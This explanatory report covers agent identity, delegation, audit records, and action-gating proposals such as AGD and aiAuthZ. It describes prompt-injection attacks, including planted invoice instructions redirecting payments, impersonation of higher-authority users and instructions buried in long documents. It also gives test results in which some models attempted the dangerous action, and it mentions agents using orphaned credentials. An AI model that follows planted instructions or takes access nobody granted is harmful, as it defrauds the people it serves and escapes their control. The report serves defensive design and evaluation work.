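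Engineers are working on how to move permissions across the boundary. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a two-stage exchange. B asks the benefits office's authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the payroll company's authorization server. B then presents the statement to the company's server and receives a token that works at the company. Because the company's server writes this token, it can use permissions that the company understands. But the company's server has to rely on the office's server for information about everything that happened earlier, and it may leave some of that history out of the new token.

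A second specification, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, covers a narrower, more common case, in which an office rents several online services and signs its staff in to all of them through one login provider. Since every service already relies on that provider for logins, the provider can also vouch for an agent that connects one service to another on Mara's behalf. This would suit a rented letter-writing service, but not a payroll company that has never accepted the office's logins.

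Another draft, AIMS, combines identity, proof, tokens and delegated authority in one model for agents. NHIMG, a group that specialises in software and machine identities, interprets the draft as requiring the system to preserve who authorised the delegation, what the agent may do under it and when it ends. NHIMG considers this much harder than managing credentials, because the limits can change with the task or what the user wants.

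A commenter on NIST's August post, from the company Hushmesh, doubts that any extension of today's standards will be enough. Anyone who accepts an agent's credentials also depends on the administrators, keys and infrastructure of the organisation that issued them, and these dependencies add up as agents from more organisations join the chain. Hushmesh has its own architecture to promote, but the observation seems right. For now, the payroll company's most practical option is probably a contract that makes the benefits office answerable for every request its agents send. The company could then hold the office responsible if B asked for too much, though it still couldn't detect this at the time.

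### Revocation and keys

Suppose that at 09:20 the office learns that an attacker has hijacked the housing agent. It stops the agent's process and deletes the agent's entry from the SPIFFE register so that the certificate can't be renewed. It also sends a SCIM message to close the agent's accounts, but this reaches only the systems connected to SCIM. The tokens the agent already holds are harder to cancel, because many services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but those services accept a revoked token until it expires.

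A chain can make the delay longer. If every token lasts ten minutes and no server checks for revocation before exchanging one, the attacker could use A's token in its last second to get one for B, then use B's in its last second to get one for C. Access would then continue for almost thirty minutes after the office had revoked A's token. If no token may outlast the one it came from, as in the table above, the limit is ten minutes.

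Services can shorten the delay further by checking each token with the issuing server before accepting it, but every request then takes longer, and work stops if the server fails. The issuer can also warn services when it revokes a token, but a service in another organisation must first subscribe to those warnings. None of these measures can recall data that an agent has already read or passed on.

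If Mara resigns, the office closes her account, but the housing agent may still have a job scheduled for every Monday in her name. Unless closing her account also cancels the authority she delegated, the agent will keep acting for someone who no longer works there. NIST also warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to get access that nobody meant it to have.

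The concept paper leaves open how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. SPIFFE handles much of the routine work by replacing keys about every hour, without anyone having to copy them by hand. This makes the central server's signing key more valuable to a thief, who could use it to create an identity for any agent in the office. Some outside services accept only an old-style key that works for whoever holds it. According to NIST, people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. The office can lower this risk by keeping the key in a separate gateway that calls the service for the agent, so the agent never has access to the key.

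### What organisations do now

The most quoted adoption figures come from companies that sell products in this market. Gravitee, the source of the earlier figures on separate identities (21.9%) and shared keys (45.6%), sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs. It surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. The 45.6% refers only to teams that use shared keys when their agents authenticate to one another, not to other ways an agent might log in, though people often describe it more broadly.

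The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in late 2025 for Strata Identity, which sells identity software. Asked how their agents authenticate, 44% named fixed keys, 43% usernames and passwords, and 35% shared service accounts (respondents could choose several answers). Only 28% said they could trace an agent's actions to a person across all their systems.

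Both surveys' sponsors benefit if buyers worry about agent identity, and respondents may have interpreted "treating an agent as a separate identity" differently. But the two surveys' results are consistent, and NIST, which has no commercial interest, also describes people giving agents their own credentials as a common pattern.

Convenience explains much of this. A shared key takes a minute to set up, while the arrangement for Mara's request needs a register, two kinds of server and services that understand the tokens. In *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, a response to a separate NIST consultation, the OpenID Foundation warns that teams will cut corners if the requirements are too burdensome. It asks NIST to point organisations to practical standards and avoid prescriptive mandates.

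### A valid token and the wrong letter

Suppose the housing agent has a valid certificate, its token names both Mara and the agent, and its permissions cover case 318 and one letter. The agent then compares the tenant's monthly income with an annual figure from the tax data, finds a huge difference and drafts a letter accusing the tenant of fraud. Every check passes, because the token lists permitted operations and drafting a letter is one of them. Mara wanted a correct comparison, but the token has no field for that.

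One question in the concept paper is how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions". The agent could attach a statement of purpose to each request, but the same model that misread the figures would write the statement, and an attacker who had hijacked the agent could dictate it.

An agent can also reveal sensitive information by combining data that a user has permission to see separately. Mara may be allowed to see which tenants are behind on rent and, separately, how many tenants in each building have a medical exemption. The agent might combine the two and reveal that a particular tenant is ill. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of combined data, and whether the user is entitled to see the result.

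Intent also matters for blame. A token with Mara's name on it is good evidence that she gave the agent a task, but weak evidence that she wanted this letter. Two industry coalitions made a similar point in comments to NIST, which Kotz summarises. They said investigators need records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did.

NIST warns that asking Mara to approve each step can backfire. Attackers have long exploited login systems that send approval requests to a phone, by sending so many that the user finally taps "allow". An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, and the approvals in the log then mean very little. Agents can also use these requests to ask for passwords. The August post mentions one alternative, a "flight plan", in which the user approves a set of planned actions at the start. Mara would have fewer requests to read, and probably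 more reason to read them carefully, though a plan can't anticipate everything the agent will find in the file.

Tracking data flows, the fifth area in the concept paper, could help with part of the problem. If the office's software records where each instruction came from, it can treat Mara's request differently from a sentence in a document the tenant uploaded. If that sentence is an instruction to send the letter to a new address, the software can refuse it without working out what Mara meant. Tracking would not catch the mistaken comparison of monthly and annual income, since both figures came from legitimate sources.

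## Signed records across organisations: the IETF auditing architecture

An organisation's records end where another organisation's agent takes over. If a job passes through three companies, an investigator gets three logs in three formats, with no reliable way to match their entries. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common way to make and link such records. Kühlewind and Birkholz, who work at the telecoms company Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in May 2026 and revised it in September.

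In the draft's first example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake. The draft is meant to let an auditor find out afterwards. Using the records to stop a purchase in progress is outside its scope.

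### The records of one booking

Kühlewind and Birkholz define four types of record. An interaction record contains what people and agents tell each other, including prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. A delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, what that authority covers and its limits. An action record describes an action at the point where it took effect, such as the airline's reservation system. An authorization transition record captures a change in permissions, for example when a user approves something or a permission expires. This last type matters most for agents that work for days or weeks, because their permissions may change several times.

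Suppose the user is called Lena, she wants to fly to Lisbon, and the ticket costs €940. The draft doesn't work its example out in this detail, but the records might look like this:

| No. | Type | Made by | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | Lena's app | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 3 March, €200 at most" | |
| 2 | Authorization transition | Lena's app | Lena's agent may buy one ticket for up to €200 | 1 |
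| 3 | Delegation | Lena's agent | The agency's agent may book one economy seat for up to €200 | 2 |
| 4 | Delegation | Booking agency's agent | The airline's agent may sell one seat in any class, with no price limit | 3 |
| 5 | Action | Airline's reservation system | Sold one non-cancellable business-class seat for €940 | 4 |

The auditor works back from the ticket to find where the price limit disappeared. The limit is in record 3 but not in record 4, so the booking agency's agent passed on more authority than it had received. If record 3 had lacked the limit, the fault would lie with Lena's agent. If record 4 had included it, the fault would lie with the airline's agent for ignoring it.

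The agency might object that its agent never received a limit. The draft treats messages between agents as interactions, so both sides should have a record of the message. Services also record each request as it reached them, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. The objection fails if Lena's agent and the agency hold the same message with the same fingerprint.

Agents already use OAuth tokens, which can list the earlier agents in a chain but not the permissions each one held. Delegation records would include those permissions. Kühlewind and Birkholz want every handover between organisations recorded in enough detail that an auditing service on either side can interpret it without access to the other side's systems.

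Even good records won't settle every complaint. In the draft's example, the user asks only for a "cheap" flight. A business-class ticket plainly isn't what the user meant, but an economy ticket for €350 might be, so an auditor would have to decide what "cheap" means.

### How the records find each other

Different companies hold the five records, so the records need some shared data, which Kühlewind and Birkholz call the audit context. This small set of data travels with each request, in the headers of a web request or inside the access token. It contains an identifier for the whole job, a reference to the previous event, the agent now acting, the person or organisation it acts for, the chain of agents so far, and a reference to the permissions in force. Each participant copies these into its own records. An auditor can later gather every record with the same job identifier and put them in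 order, so no central system has to monitor the job.

Engineers already follow requests through large systems this way, using a web standard called Trace Context. The standard would need extra fields for identity, delegation and permissions. It also depends on every agent passing the context on. If the agency's agent drops the job identifier, the airline will still have a record of the sale, but the auditor will have to find it by ticket number or time.

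The draft's sample records show that the formats are at an early stage. In one sample, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 using the permission "calendar.write". In another, with the same job identifier, the user grants that permission at 10:02. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples as illustrations with placeholder names, so the discrepancy is probably accidental. In a real audit it would be a finding, because the agent acted two minutes before it had permission.

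The sample delegation record contains a permission ("email.send") and an expiry time, but no field for a price limit or seat class. An auditor would need those terms to locate the fault in Lena's booking. Either later specifications would have to define fields for them, or the auditor would have to read the messages between the agents.

### Who keeps the record

If the booking agency's agent writes and stores its own records, the agency can change them after Lena complains. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records about itself are useful for monitoring. But they hold that these records alone can't give outsiders non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever made a record can't credibly deny it later. The draft therefore assigns recording to an auditing service separate from the user, the agent and the tools. The service puts each record into a standard form and signs it with its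 own key.

The draft does not always require this separation. It lets the program that hosts an agent also act as the agent's recorder, because this is easier to set up. The agent's company could then falsify the records, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest either using an independent recorder or registering the records in an outside log. The log is the weaker remedy because it only guards against later changes to what the company has already written.

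Alternatively, each agent can keep its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an external store. The copies still offer some protection. If Lena's agent received a copy of record 4 on the day of the booking, the agency could not quietly add a price limit to its own copy a week later.

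### Evidence about the software

A deployment can add either or both of two optional safeguards, depending on how strong its auditors need the evidence to be. One is attestation, which concerns the software that produced a record. In its weakest form, an agent signs its own record. The stronger form follows an IETF framework called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). The machine takes and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. A separate verifier compares the fingerprint with a list of approved values and issues a signed result, which the record can include.

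In the flight case, this could show that the agency's agent was running the version the agency had tested, with its usual settings. If an employee had installed a version without the price check, the fingerprint would be different. But a tested version can still misread a price limit, so a matching fingerprint wouldn't clear the agency. If this evidence is unavailable, the draft allows the record to include a marker of its absence, which an auditor may want to ask about.

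### A log that someone else runs

The other safeguard is a transparency log, an append-only list of records that an independent operator keeps. The draft uses the design of another IETF group, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), which developed it to track the origin of goods such as software. The auditing service signs a record and sends it to the log. The operator checks that the log accepts this kind of record from this signer, adds the record and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the record, the receipt and the operator's public key can then check that the log contains exactly that record.

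The receipt shows when the operator registered the record, which may be long after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz want important records registered before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as the network allows. If the agency waited until Lena complained, it could write a favourable record and still get a valid receipt. An auditor would have to notice that the receipt was dated a week after the ticket.

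A receipt has to be short, even when the log is enormous, and the usual way to achieve this is a Merkle tree. It combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. Take a log with four entries, r₁ to r₄, where r₃ is the agency's delegation record, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

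h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(a ‖ b)

To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄ and a. The auditor hashes r₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get b, and combines a with b to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, r₃ is in the log. If someone has changed even one character of r₃, the result will not match, and it is infeasible to find other values of h₄ and a that would make it match.

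A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, a log of eight needs three, and each further doubling adds one more. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰) therefore needs 20 hashes. With SHA-256, a common hash function with a 32-byte output, the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

To check one record in a million-entry Merkle tree, an auditor needs only that record and 20 hashes, which don't reveal what the other records say. A plain hash chain is much less convenient. To check an entry halfway through a chain of the same length against the latest fingerprint, the auditor would need the half-million entries after it, most of which concern other people.

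A similar short proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so anyone who saved yesterday's root can detect a deletion. A dishonest operator could still show Lena and the agency different trees. For deployments that need protection from this, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

### An unaltered record may still be false or incomplete

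Suppose the agency's agent writes that Lena accepted business class. The auditing service signs the record, the log issues a receipt, and the Merkle proof is correct. These show that the record hasn't changed since registration, but they aren't evidence that Lena accepted business class.

To test whether a record is true, the auditor needs another record from someone with different interests. Lena's app should have a record of her approval if she gave one, and the airline should have a record of the request it received. The draft treats the agent as untrusted and the store of records as only partly trusted, so it relies on services' own records to confirm what the store contains. This comparison works less well when one company supplies the app, the agent and the store, as a large AI company easily could.

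Missing records are harder to detect than false ones, though the links between records sometimes help. If the agency withholds record 4, the airline's record 5 refers to a record that nobody can produce, and the auditor knows where the gap is. But suppose the agency's agent also sent Lena's passport details to a hotel chain and recorded nothing. No later record refers to that message, so the five records still link together and look complete. Only the hotel chain's records could reveal the message, and the auditor would first have to think of asking for them. A Merkle tree can't help, because it can prove that an entry is present but not that every event has an entry. Zhao's proof about agents' logs also applies here, unless the extra records come from someone who saw the event.

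Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their design doesn't solve. A hostile service may refuse to record what happened on its side. The operators in all the roles may collude. And the model behind the agent may not be aligned, so it may pursue aims its users don't share. The first problem seems the most likely to come up in ordinary disputes. An airline that profits from expensive tickets has little reason to keep a detailed record of how its agent sold one, unless a law or contract requires it.

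### What the records reveal

The records that would help Lena also contain a good deal about her, possibly including her prompts, the agent's reasoning where the model exposes it, and whatever data the agent handled. Many people may be able to read a transparency log, so the draft requires later specifications to allow a log entry that contains only a fingerprint of the conversation, with the text stored elsewhere under tighter control. But an outsider who suspects that Lena wrote "book me a cheap flight to Lisbon" can check by hashing that sentence and comparing the fingerprints, so the auditing service should add a random value to the text before hashing it. Even then, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the entry reveals that an interaction took place and when.

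The audit context reveals more, because the airline could learn from it which agents had handled the request earlier, roughly how large the job was and how its parts fitted together. A shared job identifier also has the same privacy problem as an AI ID that follows an agent from service to service. Flanagan thinks deciding what information to pass on will be at least as hard as building the means to pass it.

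The draft offers several partial remedies. The identifier could be encrypted so that only a particular auditor can read it, or each service could get a different one where nobody needs to match records. An organisation sending a request outside could also replace the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code and keep the key. The airline would then learn nothing about Lena's agent. But an auditor investigating from the airline's side would have to ask the booking agency for the key, and the agency may be the party at fault.

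### Storage, and signatures that have to last

Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention periods to later guidance. The records themselves take up little space. The draft's sample action record is about 400 characters long without spaces. With signatures and a 640-byte proof, it would take up roughly 1.3 kilobytes, so a company whose agents take a million actions a day would accumulate about half a terabyte a year. The hashes in a Merkle tree of a million entries add about 67 megabytes. The conversations take up far more space. If each action leaves another 50 kilobytes of prompts, web pages and answers, the same company has to store and protect about 18 terabytes a year.

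Signatures also become harder to verify over time. An agent in this design signs with a key whose credential soon expires, so an auditor who opens the file five years later needs evidence that the credential was valid on the day of signing. The log's receipt can provide that evidence if the auditor also has the old certificates and any revocation notices.

A more serious problem would be a way to work out private keys from public ones, which a large quantum computer could do for most of the signatures in use today. A forger could then sign a new record and date it 2026. The remedy is to sign the records again with a stronger method before the old one fails. A Merkle tree makes this much less work, because one new signature on the root covers every entry. If the hash function becomes weak, though, someone has to hash all the original records again with a new one, including any conversations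 stored outside the log. That is impossible for conversations the company has deleted, perhaps to protect users' privacy.

### From draft to working group

The auditing architecture is still an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not adopted it. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the current version expires on 11 March 2027. The draft is informational, so even when finished, it would describe roles and data flows and leave the exact formats to other specifications, which Kühlewind and Birkholz list as possible future work.

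To start that work, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* to hold a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic that may interest its community. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft also backed the request, which aimed to form a working group. Kühlewind argued that existing tools each capture part of what an agent does but can't connect a user's intent, the delegations, the permissions and the results across organisations.

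Other engineers had questions about the scope. Thomas Fossati saw considerable overlap with at least four existing IETF groups, including those for OAuth and SCITT. In the same email discussion, Brooks asked how users, agents and services would assert their identities (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). Kühlewind answered that the group would rely on identifiers from other groups, and added a sentence saying so to the proposed charter.

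Kieran Sweeney, who is building a product for delegating credentials, pointed out that many of the shops consumer agents visit don't use OAuth and recognise a customer only by a cookie. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that would work there too. Kühlewind (2026) replied that the architecture should also suit other ways of granting permission, but that how to combine them along a chain was outside the group's scope, which leaves out a large part of the web for someone like Lena.

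The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026 without giving a public reason. Three of the five such sessions at that month's meeting concerned communication and coordination between AI agents (IETF, 2026), so a general lack of interest in agents can't explain the decision.

The session took place at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The IETF's agenda set aside 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and barred presentations of specific solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the architecture and the difference between logging and auditing, and three other speakers were to present use cases involving consumers, companies setting up cloud services, and audio and text conversations. Flanagan's account of the meeting, published on 1 December, mentions the session but not a decision, and the IETF does not appear to have announced a working group.

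### TRACE: evidence from the hardware

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is another option for companies that want something to install. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, took on the specification in August 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation will govern it independently of any vendor, and an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, will host the technical work.

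Like the auditing draft, TRACE draws on RATS and SCITT, but hardware evidence is central to TRACE, while attestation is optional in the draft. TRACE relies on processors that can encrypt a running program's memory so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. These processors typically also sign a statement of what software they loaded, using a key from the manufacturer. A TRACE record links this evidence to the policies that applied to the agent, the sensitivity of its data and the tools it used. An agency that altered its agent would find it hard to produce a record for the approved version, though everyone has to trust the chipmaker's design and keys.

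OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls were in force during a run, and cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It also argues that having an open-weight model's files doesn't prove that the approved version ran unmodified. One difficulty with the proposal for AI IDs is that a service can't tell which model a person is running at home. Hardware evidence could help with this, but only for people with suitable processors.

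Developers have shown early interest in TRACE, downloading its reference software almost 135,000 times in the ten weeks after its introduction in June 2026. Such counts include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they don't measure how many organisations use it.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that general adoption of TRACE would let people set limits on AI agents and "prove what they actually did", but the claim about proof is too strong. In Lena's case, a TRACE record could show that the agency's agent ran approved software under a policy against exceeding a customer's price limit. The auditor could then stop suspecting the agency of having removed the policy and look for an error by the agent. But the items Poireault lists don't include the customer's request or the airline's response, and the auditor needs both to establish that Lena asked for one ticket and got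 another.

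## A gate in front of each consequential action: Accountability-Gated Deployment and a tested design

An auditor finds the missing price limit in Lena's booking only after the airline has sold the ticket, but a check just before the sale could have stopped it. Accountability-Gated Deployment (AGD) is a proposal to put such a check before every high-impact action an agent takes outside its own software. Erik Passoja sent it to NIST in January 2026 in response to a consultation on AI agent security, and that summer attached it to a comment to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The FSB published both texts as *Response to Consultation*, by Erik P.

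AGD is the submission of one individual, Passoja, who has designed web and digital systems for more than 25 years and chairs a task force on consent in the Creator Assertions Working Group. Passoja has also applied for a US patent on protecting digital identity with watermarks and consent checks, and has filed provisional applications that extend the design to accountability for autonomous systems. Passoja might therefore gain if standards bodies adopted AGD, although Passoja asks for "open, interoperable infrastructure" in the FSB comment.

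Neither NIST nor the FSB appears to have taken up the proposal. Passoja asked NIST to publish it as a short profile with standard formats for credentials and receipts. The most common position in the responses to NIST was to extend existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Passoja presents AGD as an addition to NIST's existing controls, but it would need new credentials and registries.

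Being listed on the FSB's website is not an endorsement either. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists individuals as well as banking associations among those who responded between 10 June and 22 July. In October the FSB called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). AGD contains a similar rule, but the idea is too common to be evidence that Passoja influenced the FSB.

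### A wire transfer at the gate

Suppose the benefits office has a second agent, which pays rent to landlords. Before it starts work, an issuer gives it a signed credential. This contains the agent's identifier, the types of action it may take, start and end dates, a way to check for revocation, and references to the developer, deployer and operator as responsible parties. It also contains a fingerprint of the configuration that the issuer approved. In a simple version, with H as the hash function, the fingerprint would be:

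F = H(model ‖ surrounding software ‖ list of tools ‖ settings)

The agent now asks to wire €4,200 to a landlord. In AGD the request goes through these steps:

1. The gate intercepts the request and extracts the agent's credentials.
2. It checks the agent's identity, including the signature, the entry in a registry of agents and any revocation.
3. It checks who issued the credential naming the responsible parties, whether that credential is still valid and covers transfers, and whether its fingerprint matches the current configuration.
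4. It checks that the credentials belong with this request, so that a copy from an earlier request fails.
5. If the action moves machinery, it checks the safety interlocks.
6. It issues a short-lived token for this one request, or refuses and gives a reason code.
7. The bank's payment service checks the token and makes the transfer, and the gate signs a receipt.

If the gate refuses the transfer, it signs a receipt for the refusal instead. Passoja sums up the rule as "no credential, no action". The rule applies only to agents whose tools can make lasting changes in the outside world above a set level of risk, so ordinary chatbots are exempt.

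Passoja compares the gate to another bank's cash machine. The machine pays out only after separate authorities have checked the customer's identity, the account and the arrangement between the banks, and the banks settle up later from the record. In the FSB comment, Passoja argues that no standards body covers two of the conditions an agent's action should meet: consent that is still current when the agent relies on it, and a statement that ties a responsible party to that particular action.

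The gate is less effective against a hijacked agent. Suppose an invoice contains planted instructions and the agent asks to send the €4,200 to a stranger. The agent's credential is genuine, it covers transfers, and reading the invoice hasn't changed the configuration, so the request passes the first four steps. In Passoja's version of this case, the gate blocks the transfer because amounts above a threshold need a person's confirmation, which nobody has given. The office then depends on an employee noticing the wrong account number before confirming. A transfer below the threshold would go through unless the office had also limited who can receive money.

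### What the receipt records

The receipt for the €4,200 transfer would have twelve fields:

| Field | Content for this transfer |
|---|---|
| Time | When the payment service executed it |
| Agent | Identifier of the agent instance |
| Gate | Identifier of the gate that decided |
| Credential | Reference to the credential that authorised the agent |
| Token | Identifier of the one-request token |
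| Action class | "financial.transfer" |
| Tool | The bank's payment service |
| Parameters | Hash of the amount and account number |
| Inputs | Hashes of the invoice and other texts that influenced the request |
| Policy summary | The rules the gate applied, such as the need for confirmation |
| Previous receipt | Hash that links this receipt to the one before |
| Signature | The gate's signature |

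AGD's receipts leave out the model's internal activations and written reasoning. Passoja lists developers' fear of exposing their models as one obstacle to adoption, so this omission should make the receipts easier for them to accept.

The receipt holds only a hash of the invoice, so the office must keep the invoice itself. It must also keep the credential, which identifies the responsible parties, because the receipt only refers to it. Even with these records, a contract or a court has to settle how the developer, deployer and operator should share a loss.

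Refusal receipts can help reveal an attack, since a sudden run of them suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. But they can also pile up, because an agent may keep retrying after a refusal, where a person would read the error and stop. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) observe this in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, which describes a gate that their company, Aurite AI, runs in a few private pilots. When an agent tries an action that their system doesn't recognise, the system's list of unknown actions gets one row for each type of action and organisation, however many times the agent tries. An AGD gate that signs a receipt for every refusal would need a similar limit, or a looping agent could flood the log.

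### Three tiers of risk

Requirements rise with the possible harm:

| Tier | Uses | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life safety, critical infrastructure, large-scale finance | Third-party assessment, a person involved in irreversible actions, real-time alerts, a safe fallback, continuous checks of credentials |
| 2 | Commercial transactions, professional services | Documented controls, incident reports, standard logging |
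| 3 | Narrow and reversible tasks, or systems that only observe | Basic verification, standard logging |

The benefits office would find these tiers hard to apply. AGD's starter list sorts actions into financial, identity, communication, physical and data categories, and suspending a tenant's rent support is technically a change to a database record. The office can reverse it with one click, which might suggest the lowest tier, but the tenant in the opening example lost a flat because nobody did so for two months. An office would have to classify its actions by how a wrong action would affect people, and AGD gives little guidance on that.

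### When the checking service is down

The gate can't verify a credential if the service that reports revocations is unavailable. In that case, Passoja recommends stopping financial, identity-related and irreversible actions. Machinery should move to a safe state, in which the gate disables powerful movement but leaves sensors and communications running, because a sudden full shutdown could be dangerous. For minor reversible actions, the gate may rely on a recent stored check but must check again once it expires.

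Oswal and Cadeddu also prefer refusal, because a gate that lets everything through during a failure gives no protection when something is wrong. They acknowledge that an outage at the gate stops every agent behind it, so the gate has to be as reliable as the most critical system it governs. In the benefits office, stopping payments could harm a tenant whose rent is due that day, so the office would need staff who can still pay landlords by hand.

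### aiAuthZ, a working gateway

AGD came without a built system or test results. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, reports both for a separate design of the same general kind. Kodathala's design focuses on who sent the agent its instructions and whether that person is allowed to have the action done. It doesn't check a configuration fingerprint or name responsible parties.

An agent that reads "the office manager has approved this" can't tell whether the manager wrote it. aiAuthZ therefore gives a message's text no authority at all. Each user has a secret key K, and the user's software computes a tag for every message with a keyed hash H:

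tag = H(K, user ‖ session ‖ fingerprint of the message ‖ nonce ‖ time)

The nonce is a random value that can be used only once. The gateway also has K and recomputes the tag. It rejects the message if the tags differ, if the nonce has appeared before, or if the time falls outside a 300-second window. A session belongs to whoever sent its first verified message. Every tool call must cite the latest verified message, which eventually expires.

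The gateway then checks the tool call itself. The user's role (owner, member, guest or system) must permit the tool, and the gateway refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list. The arguments must stay within limits on file locations, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data written. A cap on the number of calls stops an agent caught in a loop. If Mara is a member who may send letters, the agent can send one for her to an approved recipient. An instruction hidden in a tenant's document can't give her an owner's powers.

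The policy and the keys are on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't rewrite the policy. Many organisations put such checks inside the agent's own program. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this the weakest place for them, because the check can fail along with the program it constrains.

aiAuthZ also logs every decision in a hash chain and issues a receipt for each message it accepts, as a QR code that people can forward or screenshot. In tests across eight kinds of handling, such as compression and cropping, 94% of the codes still verified, and the gateway accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. The receipt covers the user, the message and its fingerprint. It is evidence that Mara sent an instruction, while an AGD receipt would record the action that followed.

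An outsider has less reason to trust these records. Because the gateway has every user's key, its operator could produce a valid tag for a message that Mara never sent. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests public-key signatures when someone who doesn't trust the operator needs to verify the record. These signatures would take longer to compute and require the organisation to manage more keys.

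### Tests on 15 models

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing live agents for weaknesses. Each model ran through each scenario five times at different randomness settings. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action in any of the five runs, so the results show worst-case behavior rather than how often a model fails.

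Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in three. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in only four, though it cost roughly 20 times as much per case as the cheapest model. Qwen3 Max completed only four scenarios because its provider limited requests, and it refused in one. The models attempted the dangerous action in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario, and the gateway blocked all 44 attempts.

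That perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up, because every request came from someone who wasn't an owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and says the result is valuable because the gateway gives an office the same protection whichever model it uses.

A comparison with two simpler designs is more informative. Kodathala took the nine *Agents of Chaos* cases that a gateway could in principle address and rebuilt the logic of two other approaches:

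| Design | Cases blocked, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with verified users and limits on arguments | 9 |
| Limits on arguments only | 4 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 |

The design with argument limits alone missed five cases in which an attacker posed as someone with more authority and asked for a generally permitted tool. A gate that doesn't check who is asking must either allow the tool for everyone or forbid it for everyone, including authorized users. The zero for delegation tokens is a little unfair, as Kodathala notes, because the tokens are designed to be used with a separate policy. Kodathala tested reconstructions rather than the original systems, so the table mainly shows what each part of aiAuthZ contributes.

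### The AgentDojo test and a refused payment

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks along with planted text meant to redirect them. Kodathala ran two models on its banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each condition. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. "Spotlighting", a defence that comes with the benchmark, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions.

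| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But no attack succeeded against either model even without a defence, so this test can't show that aiAuthZ prevented a successful attack. The gateway also refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the completion rate from 100% to 80% for both models. Kodathala concludes that aiAuthZ was a net loss for Fable 5 in this test. Verifying identity didn't help block the attacker's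 calls, because the planted text triggered them through the real user's session. Any gate with the same list of recipients would have blocked the same calls.

A benefits office would face this problem every time a tenant moved to a new landlord. It could let caseworkers add recipients, but they would have to check each one, and a busy caseworker may approve the attacker's account along with the rest.

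In another test, Kodathala buried a harmful instruction in documents of up to about 48,000 tokens (word fragments). Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction in the shortest document but followed it in at least one longer document. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts across five models because it checks the tool call and doesn't read the document.

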